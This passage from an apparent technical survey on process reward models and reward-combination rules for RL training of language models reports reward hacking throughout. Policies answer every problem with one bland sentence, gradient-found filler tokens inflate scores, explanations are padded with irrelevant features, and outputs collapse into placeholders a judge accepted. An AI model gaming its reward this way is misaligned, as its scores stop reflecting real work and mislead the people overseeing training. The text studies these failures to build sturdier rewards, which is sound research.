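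The edited solutions came from ProcessBench. Some edits changed only the wording, which should not change the score. Others broke the reasoning or its connection to the question, which should lower it. The table gives the average change for the two larger models.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
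| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Paired with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models handled the changes in wording well. They were much less reliable when the content was wrong, and removing the question barely affected Qwen's scores. Scores that are already low can't fall far, so these averages probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. It's also unclear which model is worse at detecting a mismatched question. Tiwari and colleagues say Skywork reliably penalizes one and Qwen mostly doesn't, but the averages in their appendix show a larger drop for Qwen.

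The optimized text came from a search that used the reward model's gradients to find tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to AIME 2024 problems. On the smaller Skywork model, adding 100 tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised the average for eight flawed AIME 2025 solutions, which the search had not used, from 0.31 to 0.92. The tokens were mostly formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus".

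The attack worked well on only one of the three models. The larger Skywork model's average score rose only from 0.29 to 0.35, and Qwen's fell from 0.66 to 0.44. Tiwari and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance to its use of the lowest step score, since tokens that raise one step's score may lower another's.

The Qwen reward model resisted this attack, but it still failed when used for training. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems, with only a process reward model providing the reward. With the smaller Skywork reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen reward model, the score reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 steps, but accuracy fell to zero because the policy had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

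That sentence contains no error, so its lowest step score is high. It's an extreme case of the short responses that Cheng and colleagues had to guard against. The low accuracy is less informative, because a general model of this size solves very few AIME problems anyway. The runs show that a score can become almost perfect without any matching improvement in the answers.

To find out how much of Skywork's increase came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing their mathematical content. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 after rephrasing. The share of the gain that disappeared was

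(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) ≈ 43%

The other 57% survived rephrasing, but accuracy was so low that it's hard to attribute this share to better reasoning. It could come from elaborate but faulty mathematics, which rephrasing would preserve. The 43% figure also applies to only one small reward model. In the editing test, rephrasing ordinary solutions had reduced the larger Skywork model's scores by just 0.02. Training therefore seems to have led to stylistic features that are rare in ordinary solutions, and there was little sign of this in a test on ordinary solutions.

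### Extra steps, reordered steps and unfamiliar styles

Shihab and colleagues tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions to mathematics problems, about half of which contained deliberate errors. The researchers added steps that restated earlier work, changed the order of steps that didn't depend on each other, or inserted phrases such as "clearly". None of these changes affected the final answer, and human raters checked a sample to make sure the reasoning was still valid.

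The models had different weaknesses. Restating steps raised the score by more than 10% for 47.6% of solutions with the Qwen model and 38.8% with a DeepSeek model. Reordering raised it that much for 32.8% of solutions with *Math-Shepherd*'s model and 30.2% with Skywork's. Confident phrases had much less effect.

An equal rise in every response's score would cancel out in GRPO, so it also matters whether the score still tracks right answers. Shihab and colleagues measured the correlation between score and correctness. For *Math-Shepherd*'s model, it fell from a baseline of 0.38 by 0.15 after reordering and by 0.13 after restatement, even though restatement slightly lowered the average score. For the Qwen model, restatement reduced the correlation from 0.43 to about 0.35. These tests used fixed solutions and no training, so they show weaknesses that a policy might exploit, but not that it would.

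A policy can also produce responses unlike the reward model's training data without exploiting the reward model. Many process reward models learned from conventional solutions, which look little like R1-Zero's long, self-checking responses. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, used process reward models to guide seven language models during generation. Guidance helped conventional mathematics models, but it didn't help reasoning models and sometimes made them worse.

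They then analysed the Qwen reward model with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features. Of the reasoning features they examined, 80% responded to formatting, such as spacing and punctuation, rather than to mathematical content. The experiment tested guidance during writing, not training, but a score that misjudges this style would also give poor feedback to a policy that is adopting it.

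When Palandye and colleagues trained their half-billion-parameter model on step scores alone, its solutions were often self-contradictory, even though the individual steps looked reasonable.

### Training against verifiers with known faults

Mathematics has no exact measure of sound reasoning to compare a learned score with. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler task that does. In this task, a program called a policy gate allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a computer can work out exactly which features determine each decision.

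If a gate stops guests from deleting files, for example, "guest" and "delete" together settle the decision whatever the other eight features are. The researchers call such a set a minimal sufficient reason, provided that no feature can be removed from it. The model in training has to state the gate's decision and cite the features behind it. Its exact score is the harmonic mean of two quantities, less small penalties for excessive length and wrong decisions:

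- precision, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason;
- recall, the largest share of any one minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites.

An explanation that cites eight features when only three matter has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it scores about 0.55.

The researchers then built faulty verifiers and trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, against each one for 150 steps. The faulty verifier supplied the reward, and the exact verifier also scored every response but did not affect training. Before training, the researchers measured each verifier's selection error, the chance that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher (0.5 for a coin flip). The model's score from the exact verifier was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from separate runs.

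| Verifier | Selection error | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only recall | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
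| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses an outdated gate with one rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The verifier that checks whether the cited features settle the decision does not penalise irrelevant ones, so the policy learned to add them. Over training, the number of cited features rose from five or six to seven or eight. In one run, the verifier's score on held-out gates reached 0.94 while the exact score fell to 0.667. Training against the recall-only verifier also led the policy to add irrelevant features.

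Checking only the decision failed differently, because the model already got nearly every decision right. In 137 of the 150 steps, all its responses earned the same reward and so provided no training signal. This is the problem of uniform groups described earlier, caused here by decisions that were much easier to get right than the reasons. Random misreading weakened the training signal but never stopped it. The outdated gate did little harm because, although it was often wrong about the size of a score, it was seldom wrong about which of two explanations was better.

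Selection error alone doesn't predict the damage. The verifier that misread 30% of features had a higher selection error than the one that ignored irrelevant features, yet they lowered the final score by about the same amount. Arunkumar and colleagues fit the results with a simple rule:

damage ≈ β · s · u

Damage is the gap between the model's final exact score and that of a model trained on the exact reward. The predicted damage is β × s × u, where s is the selection error measured on the training gates and u is the share of training steps on which the responses earned different rewards. The coefficient β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. If s is 0.2 and u is 0.6, the predicted damage is 0.22 for an overrating verifier and 0.09 for an underrating one.

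This asymmetry may arise because the policy loses only some useful feedback when a verifier underrates good work, whereas overrating bad work that the policy can easily produce trains the policy towards that work. Response E to the problem about Sam's dimes is dangerous for this reason, since it receives a high score despite its faulty method.

The numbers in the rule do not apply generally. The researchers fitted the rule after the first set of runs, then repeated the experiment with different software, a second model and other settings. The padding verifier did damage in all ten repeat runs, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in seven. But it was only between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally, and five planned attempts to explain the difference failed. Overrating again did more damage than underrating, by a factor of 3.2 (interval 1.0 to 10.5).

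Training with the language-model judge did no measurable harm, but this was tested in only one run. The judge's selection error was low and it slightly underrated explanations, so the rule predicted little damage. The researchers had expected harm because the judge overrated the untrained model's explanations in the training setting. A developer considering such a judge could make the same measurement beforehand, but would need explanations of known quality, which in mathematics means having someone grade them.

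### Retraining the reward model

A reward model's errors grow more serious as the policy's solutions move away from those the reward model was trained on. One remedy is to collect new solutions from the updated policy and retrain the reward model on them. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, tried this in ALFWorld, a text game where an agent does household tasks by typing commands such as "go to shelf 1". The policy and the reward model both came from Llama 3.2 3B. The reward model learned to predict how likely an action was to lead to success, based on recorded games in which the policy had taken that action in the same situation.

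With a reward model trained on 10,000 recorded games, the policy's success rate climbed to 82%. Training beyond about 400 steps reduced it to 70%, while the learned score on validation tasks kept rising. Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge once the policy began to exploit one of them. All the scores rose together, so comparing them did not reveal the exploitation.

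Retraining the reward model worked better. Choudhury stopped each round before the decline, gathered new games and trained a new reward model on them. A KL penalty kept each new policy close to the one that had played those games. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1%, with just over half of the gain coming in the second round. Knowing when to stop required measuring actual success rather than relying on the learned score. The need for retraining is also one reason DeepSeek's developers left learned rewards out of reasoning training.

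Simple ways of detecting manipulated solutions have been weaker. Shihab and colleagues took the lower of *Math-Shepherd*'s score and a language-model critic's score, which separated manipulated from honest solutions with an AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Flagging unusually high scores caught almost no manipulated solutions, because their scores were within the normal range. Penalizing length helped against extra steps but not against reordering, which leaves the length unchanged.

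Clip with Delta has the broadest support of the remedies tested in mathematics. It was tested on six models without a collapse, though always alongside a reward for right answers. The worst-step method worked on three base models and did best with some correctness reward added. Retraining has been shown to work on one model in one game. None of these experiments trained a policy with more than 7 billion parameters, and a stronger policy may be better at finding a reward model's errors. Arunkumar and colleagues saw a small sign of this with Phi-3.5-mini, the second model in their repeat runs. When they gave it more preparatory training, its starting score rose from 0.67 to 0.76, and the damage from the padding verifier rose from 0.02 to 0.09.

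## How can the two rewards be combined, and which errors survive?

Most of the successful remedies in the last section kept a reward for right answers alongside the learned score. A rule for combining the two has to determine the reward when a right answer has a low score or a wrong answer has a high one.

Let c be the checker's verdict, +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let s be the learned score. A weighted sum adds them:

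R = c + w·s

where w is the weight of the score. A gate counts the score only if the answer is right:

R = s for a right answer

R = 0 for a wrong answer

Feng and colleagues use a maximum. A wrong answer gets a negative reward, while a right one gets a flat positive reward or the learned score, whichever is greater. With flat rewards of +1 and −1, the rule is

R = max(1, s) for a right answer

R = −1 for a wrong answer

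The table applies these rules to the five responses about Sam's dimes, with w = 1 and the same invented scores as before. Each cell shows the reward, then the advantage in brackets.

| Rule | A (sound, right) | B (jumps to the answer) | C (near miss) | D (wrong throughout) | E (flawed, right, overrated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 1 (+0.80) | 1 (+0.80) | −1 (−1.20) | −1 (−1.20) | 1 (+0.80) |
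| Score alone | 1.8 (+0.88) | 0.2 (−0.72) | 1.5 (+0.58) | −1.3 (−2.22) | 2.4 (+1.48) |
| Sum | 2.8 (+1.68) | 1.2 (+0.08) | 0.5 (−0.62) | −2.3 (−3.42) | 3.4 (+2.28) |
| Gate | 1.8 (+0.92) | 0.2 (−0.68) | 0 (−0.88) | 0 (−0.88) | 2.4 (+1.52) |
| Maximum | 1.8 (+1.16) | 1 (+0.36) | −1 (−1.64) | −1 (−1.64) | 2.4 (+1.76) |

E ranks first under every rule that uses the learned score. It leads A by 0.6 each time, which is the gap between their learned scores. Both answers are right, so the checker can't reduce this gap, and all three combined rules keep the reward model's full error.

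In this group, C gets a positive advantage only when the score is used alone. The combined rules stop training from reinforcing the mistake 16 / 2 = 7, but they also penalize C's sound first step. A and C both open with 9 + 7 = 16, so that step receives the sum of their advantages, which is +1.06 under the sum rule, +0.04 under the gate and −0.48 under the maximum. The maximum is slightly worse here than correctness alone, which gives −0.40. It also gives E's faulty opening +1.76.

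The sum still ranks C well above D, whereas the gate and the maximum treat them alike. Under the sum, a wrong answer ranks above a right one when its score is higher by more than 2/w. C's score is 1.3 higher than B's, so C would rank above B if w were above about 1.54. C's advantage would become positive if w were above about 2.07.

### Underrated solutions and poor ones

The rules differ most on B, a right answer with a low score. The gate makes B less likely, and the maximum makes it more likely. Feng and colleagues chose the maximum to avoid some of the reward model's errors, and it helps when a sound solution gets too low a score. If the reward model had given A a score of 0.2 instead of 1.8, A would get an advantage of −0.36 under the gate but would still get +0.52 under the maximum.

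But B's answer is also correct, and its score of 0.2 is deserved. These rules use only the verdict and the score, so they cannot distinguish an underrated sound solution from a poor one when both match. Both solutions are protected by the maximum and demoted by the gate.

"Rescuing" a correct but poorly rated rationale can therefore mean keeping its credit, which an underrated solution needs. It can also mean ranking better rationales above it, so that the policy keeps the right answer but moves to better reasoning, which B needs. With the original scores, the maximum does both for B, which gets +0.36 while A gets +1.16.

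The protection also weakens as the policy improves. Suppose the policy stops giving wrong answers, so that only A, B and E remain. Under the maximum, their advantages become +0.07, −0.73 and +0.67. B still gets its flat reward of 1, but that is now the lowest reward in the group. An underrated sound solution would lose its protection in the same way.

Whether to protect or demote low-scored right answers depends on how many of them are sound. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, provide a rough measurement. They took about 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and had Claude judge the reasoning. It found flaws in 26.28% of the right answers. The researchers then ranked the right answers by the Qwen team's process reward model and removed the lower half, which contained 65.88% of the flawed ones. Removing a random half would have caught 50%. For every 1,000 right answers, these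 percentages imply the following counts:

| | Sound | Flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-scored half | 410 | 90 |
| Lower-scored half | 327 | 173 |

About two thirds of the right answers in the lower half were sound, so demoting them all would have affected nearly twice as many sound solutions as flawed ones. In the higher half, 18% were flawed. These figures rely on one model's judgment of another small model's solutions, but they suggest that both underrating and overrating are common.

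### Filtering by agreement

Ye and colleagues use the score to choose training samples and then train on the correctness reward. Their method, PROF, generates more responses than it needs and gives each a consistency value:

consistency = c · (average step score − penalty)

The penalty applies to solutions with only one step or with too many, two forms of reward hacking described in the last section. PROF keeps the right answers with the highest step scores and the wrong answers with the lowest, though one variant selects the wrong answers at random. The printed algorithm, read literally, keeps the highest-scoring wrong answers, but the paper's abstract and introduction describe the opposite. PROF also balances the numbers of right and wrong answers as closely as possible.

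If PROF kept four of Sam's five responses, it would drop B. The correctness reward would then give A and E +1 each, and C and D −1 each. E would survive the filter, but its reward would no longer be larger than A's. A stricter filter that kept two responses would keep E and D. Training would then no longer punish the near miss, but it would reinforce only E, the overrated solution.

Because the score affects only which responses remain after filtering, a policy can't raise its reward without limit by inflating the score. Inflating the score can still help the policy, since overrated responses are more likely to pass the filter. Ye and colleagues report that PROF improved both accuracy and reasoning quality over strong baselines, but it requires generating responses that training never uses.

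### Shifts and scales

The gate and the maximum both compare the learned score with a fixed number. This is risky if the reward model learned from pairs, since its scores then have no fixed zero. With 2 subtracted from all five scores, the advantages become:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | +1.68 | +0.08 | −0.62 | −3.42 | +2.28 |
| Gate | +0.12 | −1.48 | +0.32 | +0.32 | +0.72 |
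| Maximum | +0.80 | +0.80 | −1.20 | −1.20 | +0.80 |

The maximum now rewards correctness alone, because no score exceeds the flat reward of 1. The gate is worse, because A's score is now slightly negative. A therefore earns less than a wrong answer, and training reinforces D more than A. Testing the reward model on pairs of solutions wouldn't reveal either problem, because its rankings haven't changed.

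The extra loss term that Feng and colleagues mention would limit such shifts, but it would not make 1 the right threshold. A score between 0 and 1 can never exceed a flat reward of 1, so it never affects the maximum. The flat reward would have to be lower, such as 0.5.

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, to judge 750 responses to problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. Raising the threshold for accepting an answer from 1 to 7 cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 46.4% to 18.1%, but it also cut the share of right answers accepted from 91.7% to 62.4%.

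Adding a constant to every learned score does not change the differences between answers' combined rewards, but changing the scores' scale does. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling w. Suppose correctness, scored 1 or 0, has a weight of 0.9 and the learned score has a weight of 0.1. A wrong answer then earns as much as a right one if its learned score is 9 points higher. The scale can also change during training. When Tao and colleagues trained on AceMath scores alone, the average score on hard-to-check problems rose from below 5 to above 30 in the first 100 steps.

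### Weighted sums in practice

Tao and colleagues trained models on weighted sums of the two rewards, giving correctness a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. On four sets of math problems with easy-to-check answers, these models averaged 57.6%, 58.7% and 55.9%, respectively, compared with 58.3% for correctness alone. On what appears to be HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems with hard-to-check answers, they scored 60.2% to 61.4%, compared with 61.0% for correctness alone. Tao and colleagues conclude that simple mixing destabilizes training, but in these final results the sums did about as well as correctness alone.

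*The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) varied the weights on the two rewards during training. One reward was for correctness, and the other was a handmade formula rather than a learned score. The formula combined how close the answer was to the correct one, the probability the model assigned to its own text, surface features such as length and mathematical symbols, and whether the reasoning agreed with the answer. One run began with this graded reward and shifted gradually to correctness between steps 50 and 150. Another shifted from correctness to the graded reward.

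Both runs that mixed the rewards solved 33% of 100 test problems from GSM8K, compared with 40% for correctness alone and 28% for the graded reward alone. Each run used only one random seed and the test was small, so a seven-point gap could be chance. According to the abstract, mixing the rewards made training faster and more stable, but in the results all four runs reached their best accuracy at almost the same point, and the mixed run that ended on correctness had the lowest measured stability.

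A sum can also apply to individual tokens. *BoT-GRPO* (October 2026) combines a signal for the whole response with one for each token. By default, it scores every step after the first error as zero, so response D's second step, 2 / 2 = 1, would get no credit.

### A gate for code

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, apply a gate to programming tasks, where the checker is a set of tests. Their version, Consistency-Gated GRPO, keeps a flat reward for passing and adds the learned score to it:

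R = 1 + s for a program that passes every test

R = 0 for any other program

A separate reward for correct formatting applies in both cases. The learned score lies between 0 and 1, so a correct program always earns more than an incorrect one. This prevents the reversal that a negative score caused under the simple gate.

This gate is also gentler on B. Converting the invented scores to the range from 0 to 1 with the function σ gives B 0.55, and its advantage is +0.48. More generally, if k of N responses are right, the worst case for a right answer is a score of 0 while all the other right answers score 1. Its advantage is then

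1 − (2k − 1) / N

which is positive whenever half the responses or fewer are right. When nearly all are right, low-scored right answers fall below the average and become less likely.

Fan and colleagues had a larger model write a line of reasoning, then produce improved versions and versions with deliberate flaws, such as a factual error or a logical gap. Their reward model learned to prefer the better version, without relying on right and wrong answers. On 219 pairs of reasoning that the researchers had checked by hand, it preferred the better one 62.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, reached 66.9%. Although the reward model was built specifically to judge reasoning, it would still pass many errors on to the policy.

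The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model. Its average over several coding benchmarks rose from 50.4% to 54.9% with tests alone and to 58.5% with the gated score. They also tried two alternatives to the gate. One added the score for every response, and the other was a softer gate that multiplied the score by the share of tests passed. Over 500 steps, the original gate did best and addition did worst. Under addition, the learned score came close to its maximum within 50 steps while coding performance stagnated.

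They also used the gated score to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. It averaged 51.5% over three benchmarks, compared with 48.0% when trained on correctness alone. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 83.0% in both cases. On AIME 2024 it rose from 26.7% to 33.3%, which is two more questions out of 30.

The gate stops a policy from earning credit for impressive reasoning when its program fails, but it doesn't prevent inflated reasoning from earning credit when the program passes. Fan and colleagues point out that the gate still gives a signal when every program in a group passes, whereas correctness alone gives none. But all the differences in reward within that group come from the learned score. If the trainers also divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, the advantages are exactly those of training on the score alone. The same is true of a weighted sum. Training therefore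 depends more on the learned score as the policy gets better at reaching right answers.

### HERO

Tao and colleagues' own method, HERO, rescales the scores separately among the right and wrong answers to a question. It first computes where each score lies between the lowest and highest in its group:

p = (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The reward is then

R = 1 − δ + 2δ·p for a right answer

R = −δ + 2δ·p for a wrong answer

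where δ sets how much the learned score can change the reward. The formula allows a different δ for each group, but the main experiments used the same value for both, either 0.05 or 0.1. With 0.05, right answers earn between 0.95 and 1.05, and wrong ones between −0.05 and 0.05. No wrong answer can overtake a right one, and shifting or stretching all the scores has no effect.

For Sam's dimes, the advantages of A to E are +0.42, +0.35, −0.55, −0.65 and +0.45. These are close to the +0.4 and −0.6 that a 0-or-1 correctness reward gives. E is still first, but its lead over A has shrunk from 0.6 to about 0.03. By the formula for the ideal policy, with a KL penalty of strength 0.1, this lead would multiply E's odds against A by only 1.3, compared with about 400 for the original lead. However, the main HERO runs, on Qwen3-4B-Base, used no KL penalty. Without one, even a small lead can eventually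 make E much more likely than A.

Rescaling also hides how small a difference in score was. If the two right answers in a group score 1.80 and 1.81, one gets the lowest possible reward for a right answer and the other gets the highest. In a group with only right answers, dividing by the standard deviation would then produce a full-sized update from a difference that small.

HERO partly addresses this by giving less weight to questions whose learned scores vary little and up to two or three times the normal weight to those whose scores vary widely. As the paper describes it, the reward is multiplied by this weight. The weight would cancel out if GRPO then divided by the standard deviation, so it can have an effect only if the trainers apply it after the division or skip the division. Accuracy on the easy-to-check tests was 62.0% with the weighting and 60.8% without it.

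The researchers first fine-tuned each model on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, then trained it on 2,000 problems. This second set contained problems whose answers the checker could handle, problems where it tended to fail, or an equal mixture of the two. They tested the models on four collections with easy-to-check answers and two with hard-to-check answers. For the latter two, GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the reference answers. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base.

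| Training problems | Test answers | Correctness alone | Learned score alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 58.3% | 56.4% | 62.0% |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 57.1% | 54.6% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 47.4% | 55.1% | 56.8% |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 54.2% | 53.7% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 56.1% | 55.1% | 58.8% |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 58.9% | 54.0% | 64.1% |

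HERO had the highest average in all six comparisons. It also had the highest average with a second model, OctoThinker-8B, beating the better alternative by 2.0 to 5.6 points. The tables have no error bars, and one row may contain a mistake. Qwen's learned-score results on all four easy-to-check tests are identical for hard-to-check and mixed training, which is very unlikely for two separate runs.

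These results measure only final answers, so they don't show that HERO improved the reasoning behind them. When Tao and colleagues graded only the wrong answers and gave every right one the same reward, accuracy on the easy-to-check tests was 61.4%, close to the 62.0% for full HERO. Most of the improvement over correctness alone therefore probably didn't depend on ranking right answers with sound reasoning above those with flawed reasoning.

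Grading wrong answers helps most when a group contains no right ones. If the policy produced only C and D, a correctness-only reward would give it no training signal, while HERO would make C more likely and D less likely. This gives near misses credit that they don't get in the mixed group, but it also reinforces their errors. The checker may also reject some right answers. HERO can rank these above other rejected answers, but in a mixed group they still receive at most 0.05 or 0.1, far less than an accepted answer.

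### How reliable are HERO's scores?

Tao and colleagues tested how well the learned score predicted the checker's verdict on responses from one training step. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Across groups with both right and wrong answers, the mean AUROC was 0.79 and the median was 0.92. AUROC was at least 0.9 in 56.8% of these groups, but only 0.4 to 0.6, roughly chance, in 13.7%.

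These numbers measure how well the reward model's scores agree with the checker, not how well they track sound reasoning. In the example, right answers outscore wrong ones in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. E reaches the right answer by a faulty method. If the reward model penalized that method by lowering E's score from 2.4 to 0.1, E would fall below C, and AUROC would drop to 0.67 even though the scores would reflect the quality of the reasoning better.

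AUROC also doesn't test the learned score in the way HERO uses it. AUROC measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, but in HERO the checker makes that distinction, and rescaling keeps the score from affecting it. HERO uses the score only to rank right answers against each other and wrong answers against each other. A reward model with a perfect AUROC could still rank every right answer with flawed reasoning above every right answer with sound reasoning. To test these rankings, people or a reliable judge would have to grade the reasoning within each group.

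The checker still matters. When Tao and colleagues trained on the learned score alone with hard-to-check problems, MATH-500 accuracy fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero by step 150, while the average score kept rising. Training stayed stable on easy-to-check problems. Replacing HERO's 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one raised accuracy only from 62.0% to 62.8% on the easy-to-check tests and lowered it from 73.2% to 71.4% on hard-to-check problems.

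### Rubrics with a large weight on the answer

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, combine an answer check with a rubric for open-ended science questions. A small model, Qwen3-4B, decides whether the final answer matches the reference and whether the response meets each rubric item. The reward is the weighted share of these checks that it passes:

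R = (w₀·j₀ + w₁·j₁ + … + w_m·j_m) / (w₀ + w₁ + … + w_m)

Here j₀ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Each of the m rubric items also has a j value, which is 1 if the response meets the item and 0 otherwise. The answer has a weight of 4. Essential items have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls (common mistakes to avoid) 0.9.

For Sam's dimes, a rubric might have two essential items, one for counting all the dimes and one for dividing them exactly in half. Response A would earn 6/6, E would earn 5/6 because it fails the second item, and C would earn 1/6 for counting the dimes correctly. A rubric can therefore rank A above E if it includes the relevant item and the model applies it correctly.

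Chen and colleagues' formula alone doesn't prevent partial credit from making up for a wrong answer, although they call the answer term dominant and write that this cannot happen. A typical question has 14.5 rubric items, including 4.3 essential ones, so the answer accounts for about 23% to 35% of the total weight. In their example about archosaurs, the answer has a weight of 4 and the 14 rubric items have a combined weight of 11. A response with the wrong final answer that met every rubric item would earn 11/15, or 0.73, while one with the right answer that met none would earn 0.27. The protection they describe would have to come from an optional gate they mention, which generally allows rewards above 0.5 only for right answers.

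They compared this reward with two others, starting from the same model and using 100,000 open-ended questions. The starting model scored 47.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A rubric without the answer check raised the score to 48.7%, and adding the check raised it to 50.8%. A judge that only accepted or rejected each answer lowered the score from 47.5% to 42.7%.

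With the rubric alone, responses grew to more than 8,192 tokens within 100 steps, as the policy collected partial credit on many rubric items. Chen and colleagues also attribute weak training signals to the narrow spread of these rewards, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would remove much of that effect.

Results on a version of the test without answer options are harder to interpret. In the comparison, the starting model scores 16.3% and the model trained with the rubric and answer check scores 23.6%. But another table lists 24.6% for what appears to be the same starting model, which would turn the gain into a loss of one percentage point.

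The answer check is also open to reward hacking when a language model performs it. In an early run with the accept-or-reject judge, the judge accepted a meaningless placeholder in place of the final answer. The policy soon wrote nothing but placeholders, and training collapsed in less than one pass through the data. Chen and colleagues changed the instructions to require a complete and meaningful answer, but the judge still made mistakes. It rejected a largely correct response for omitting secondary details and accepted another that named only one of four expected medical conditions. A gate or a large weight on the answer would pass such errors on to the policy, because both depend on the answer check being reliable.

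## Which reward does better on short arithmetic and commonsense questions?

Feng and colleagues, who proposed the maximum rule, compared it with a correctness-only reward and with the learned score alone by training Llama 2 7B on short arithmetic and commonsense questions and changing only the reward. The model is far weaker than current ones, so its accuracy is mainly of historical interest, but the experiment allows a direct comparison of the three rewards.

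### How the three runs worked

The reward model learned from pairs of rationales. For each pair, Llama 2 was given a right answer and a wrong one, and wrote a rationale leading to each. The wrong answer was a random number from 0 to 100 for arithmetic and one of the wrong options for multiple-choice questions. Feng and colleagues also filtered the rationales by their text. A good rationale had to contain the right answer and none of the wrong ones, and on multiple-choice questions it had to include the wording of the chosen option as well as its letter.

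These choices limit what the reward model can learn. If the wrong answer for Sam's dimes is 73, a rationale that reaches it needs a far cruder error than response E's, so the reward model is trained on few of the subtle mistakes that a policy makes. The text filter would also remove good rationales that reject wrong options by name, though eliminating options is a sensible way to answer a five-option question.

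The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the good rationales and continued training with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO is based on. One run rewarded right answers and penalized wrong ones. Another used the learned score, and a third used the maximum rule, which gives a right answer the flat reward or the learned score, whichever is greater. The table shows accuracy on the test questions. The last column shows the gap between the maximum rule and correctness alone as a number of questions.

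| Dataset | Test questions | Fine-tuned only | Correctness | Learned score | Maximum rule | Lead of maximum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 152 | 71.05% | 75.00% | 74.34% | 76.32% | 2 |
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 119 | 65.55% | 73.11% | 68.06% | 76.47% | 4 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 180 | 53.33% | 76.11% | 68.33% | 80.00% | 7 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 300 | 40.67% | 50.67% | 54.00% | 55.33% | 14 |
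| Date Understanding | 111 | 83.78% | 87.39% | 86.49% | 87.39% | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 69.53% | 77.64% | 76.33% | 77.97% | 4 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 687 | 60.84% | 65.21% | 64.77% | 66.08% | 6 |

Across all 2,770 questions, correctness-only training gave 219 more right answers than fine-tuning alone, and the maximum rule added another 37. Twenty-seven of those 37 came from the 751 arithmetic questions, and only 10 came from the 1,908 questions in CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA.

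Using the learned score alone as the reward led to 31 fewer right answers than using correctness. Feng and colleagues suspect reward hacking, perhaps because the reward model had little training data. On SingleEq, responses with higher scores were more often right, but the scores of wrong responses varied widely and some were high. They conclude that the learned score falls short of the correctness reward, but this leaves out SVAMP, where the learned score got 10 more questions right.

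The maximum rule never scored below the correctness reward, but the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. Its StrategyQA results give some idea of how much chance could matter. Training with the maximum rule corrected 92 of the fine-tuned model's wrong answers and made 56 of its right ones wrong. If the policies trained on correctness and on the maximum rule gave different answers to only 36 questions, and chance decided which was right each time, a gap of six or more questions would appear in about 40% of comparisons.

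Feng and colleagues also don't report the size of the flat reward, so it isn't clear how often the learned score exceeded it and had any effect. Their breakdown for AddSub also conflicts with their main results. They highlight the breakdown because reinforcement learning corrected 59 errors that fine-tuning had introduced. But it implies that the fine-tuned model answered only 8 of the 119 questions correctly, while the main results imply 78.

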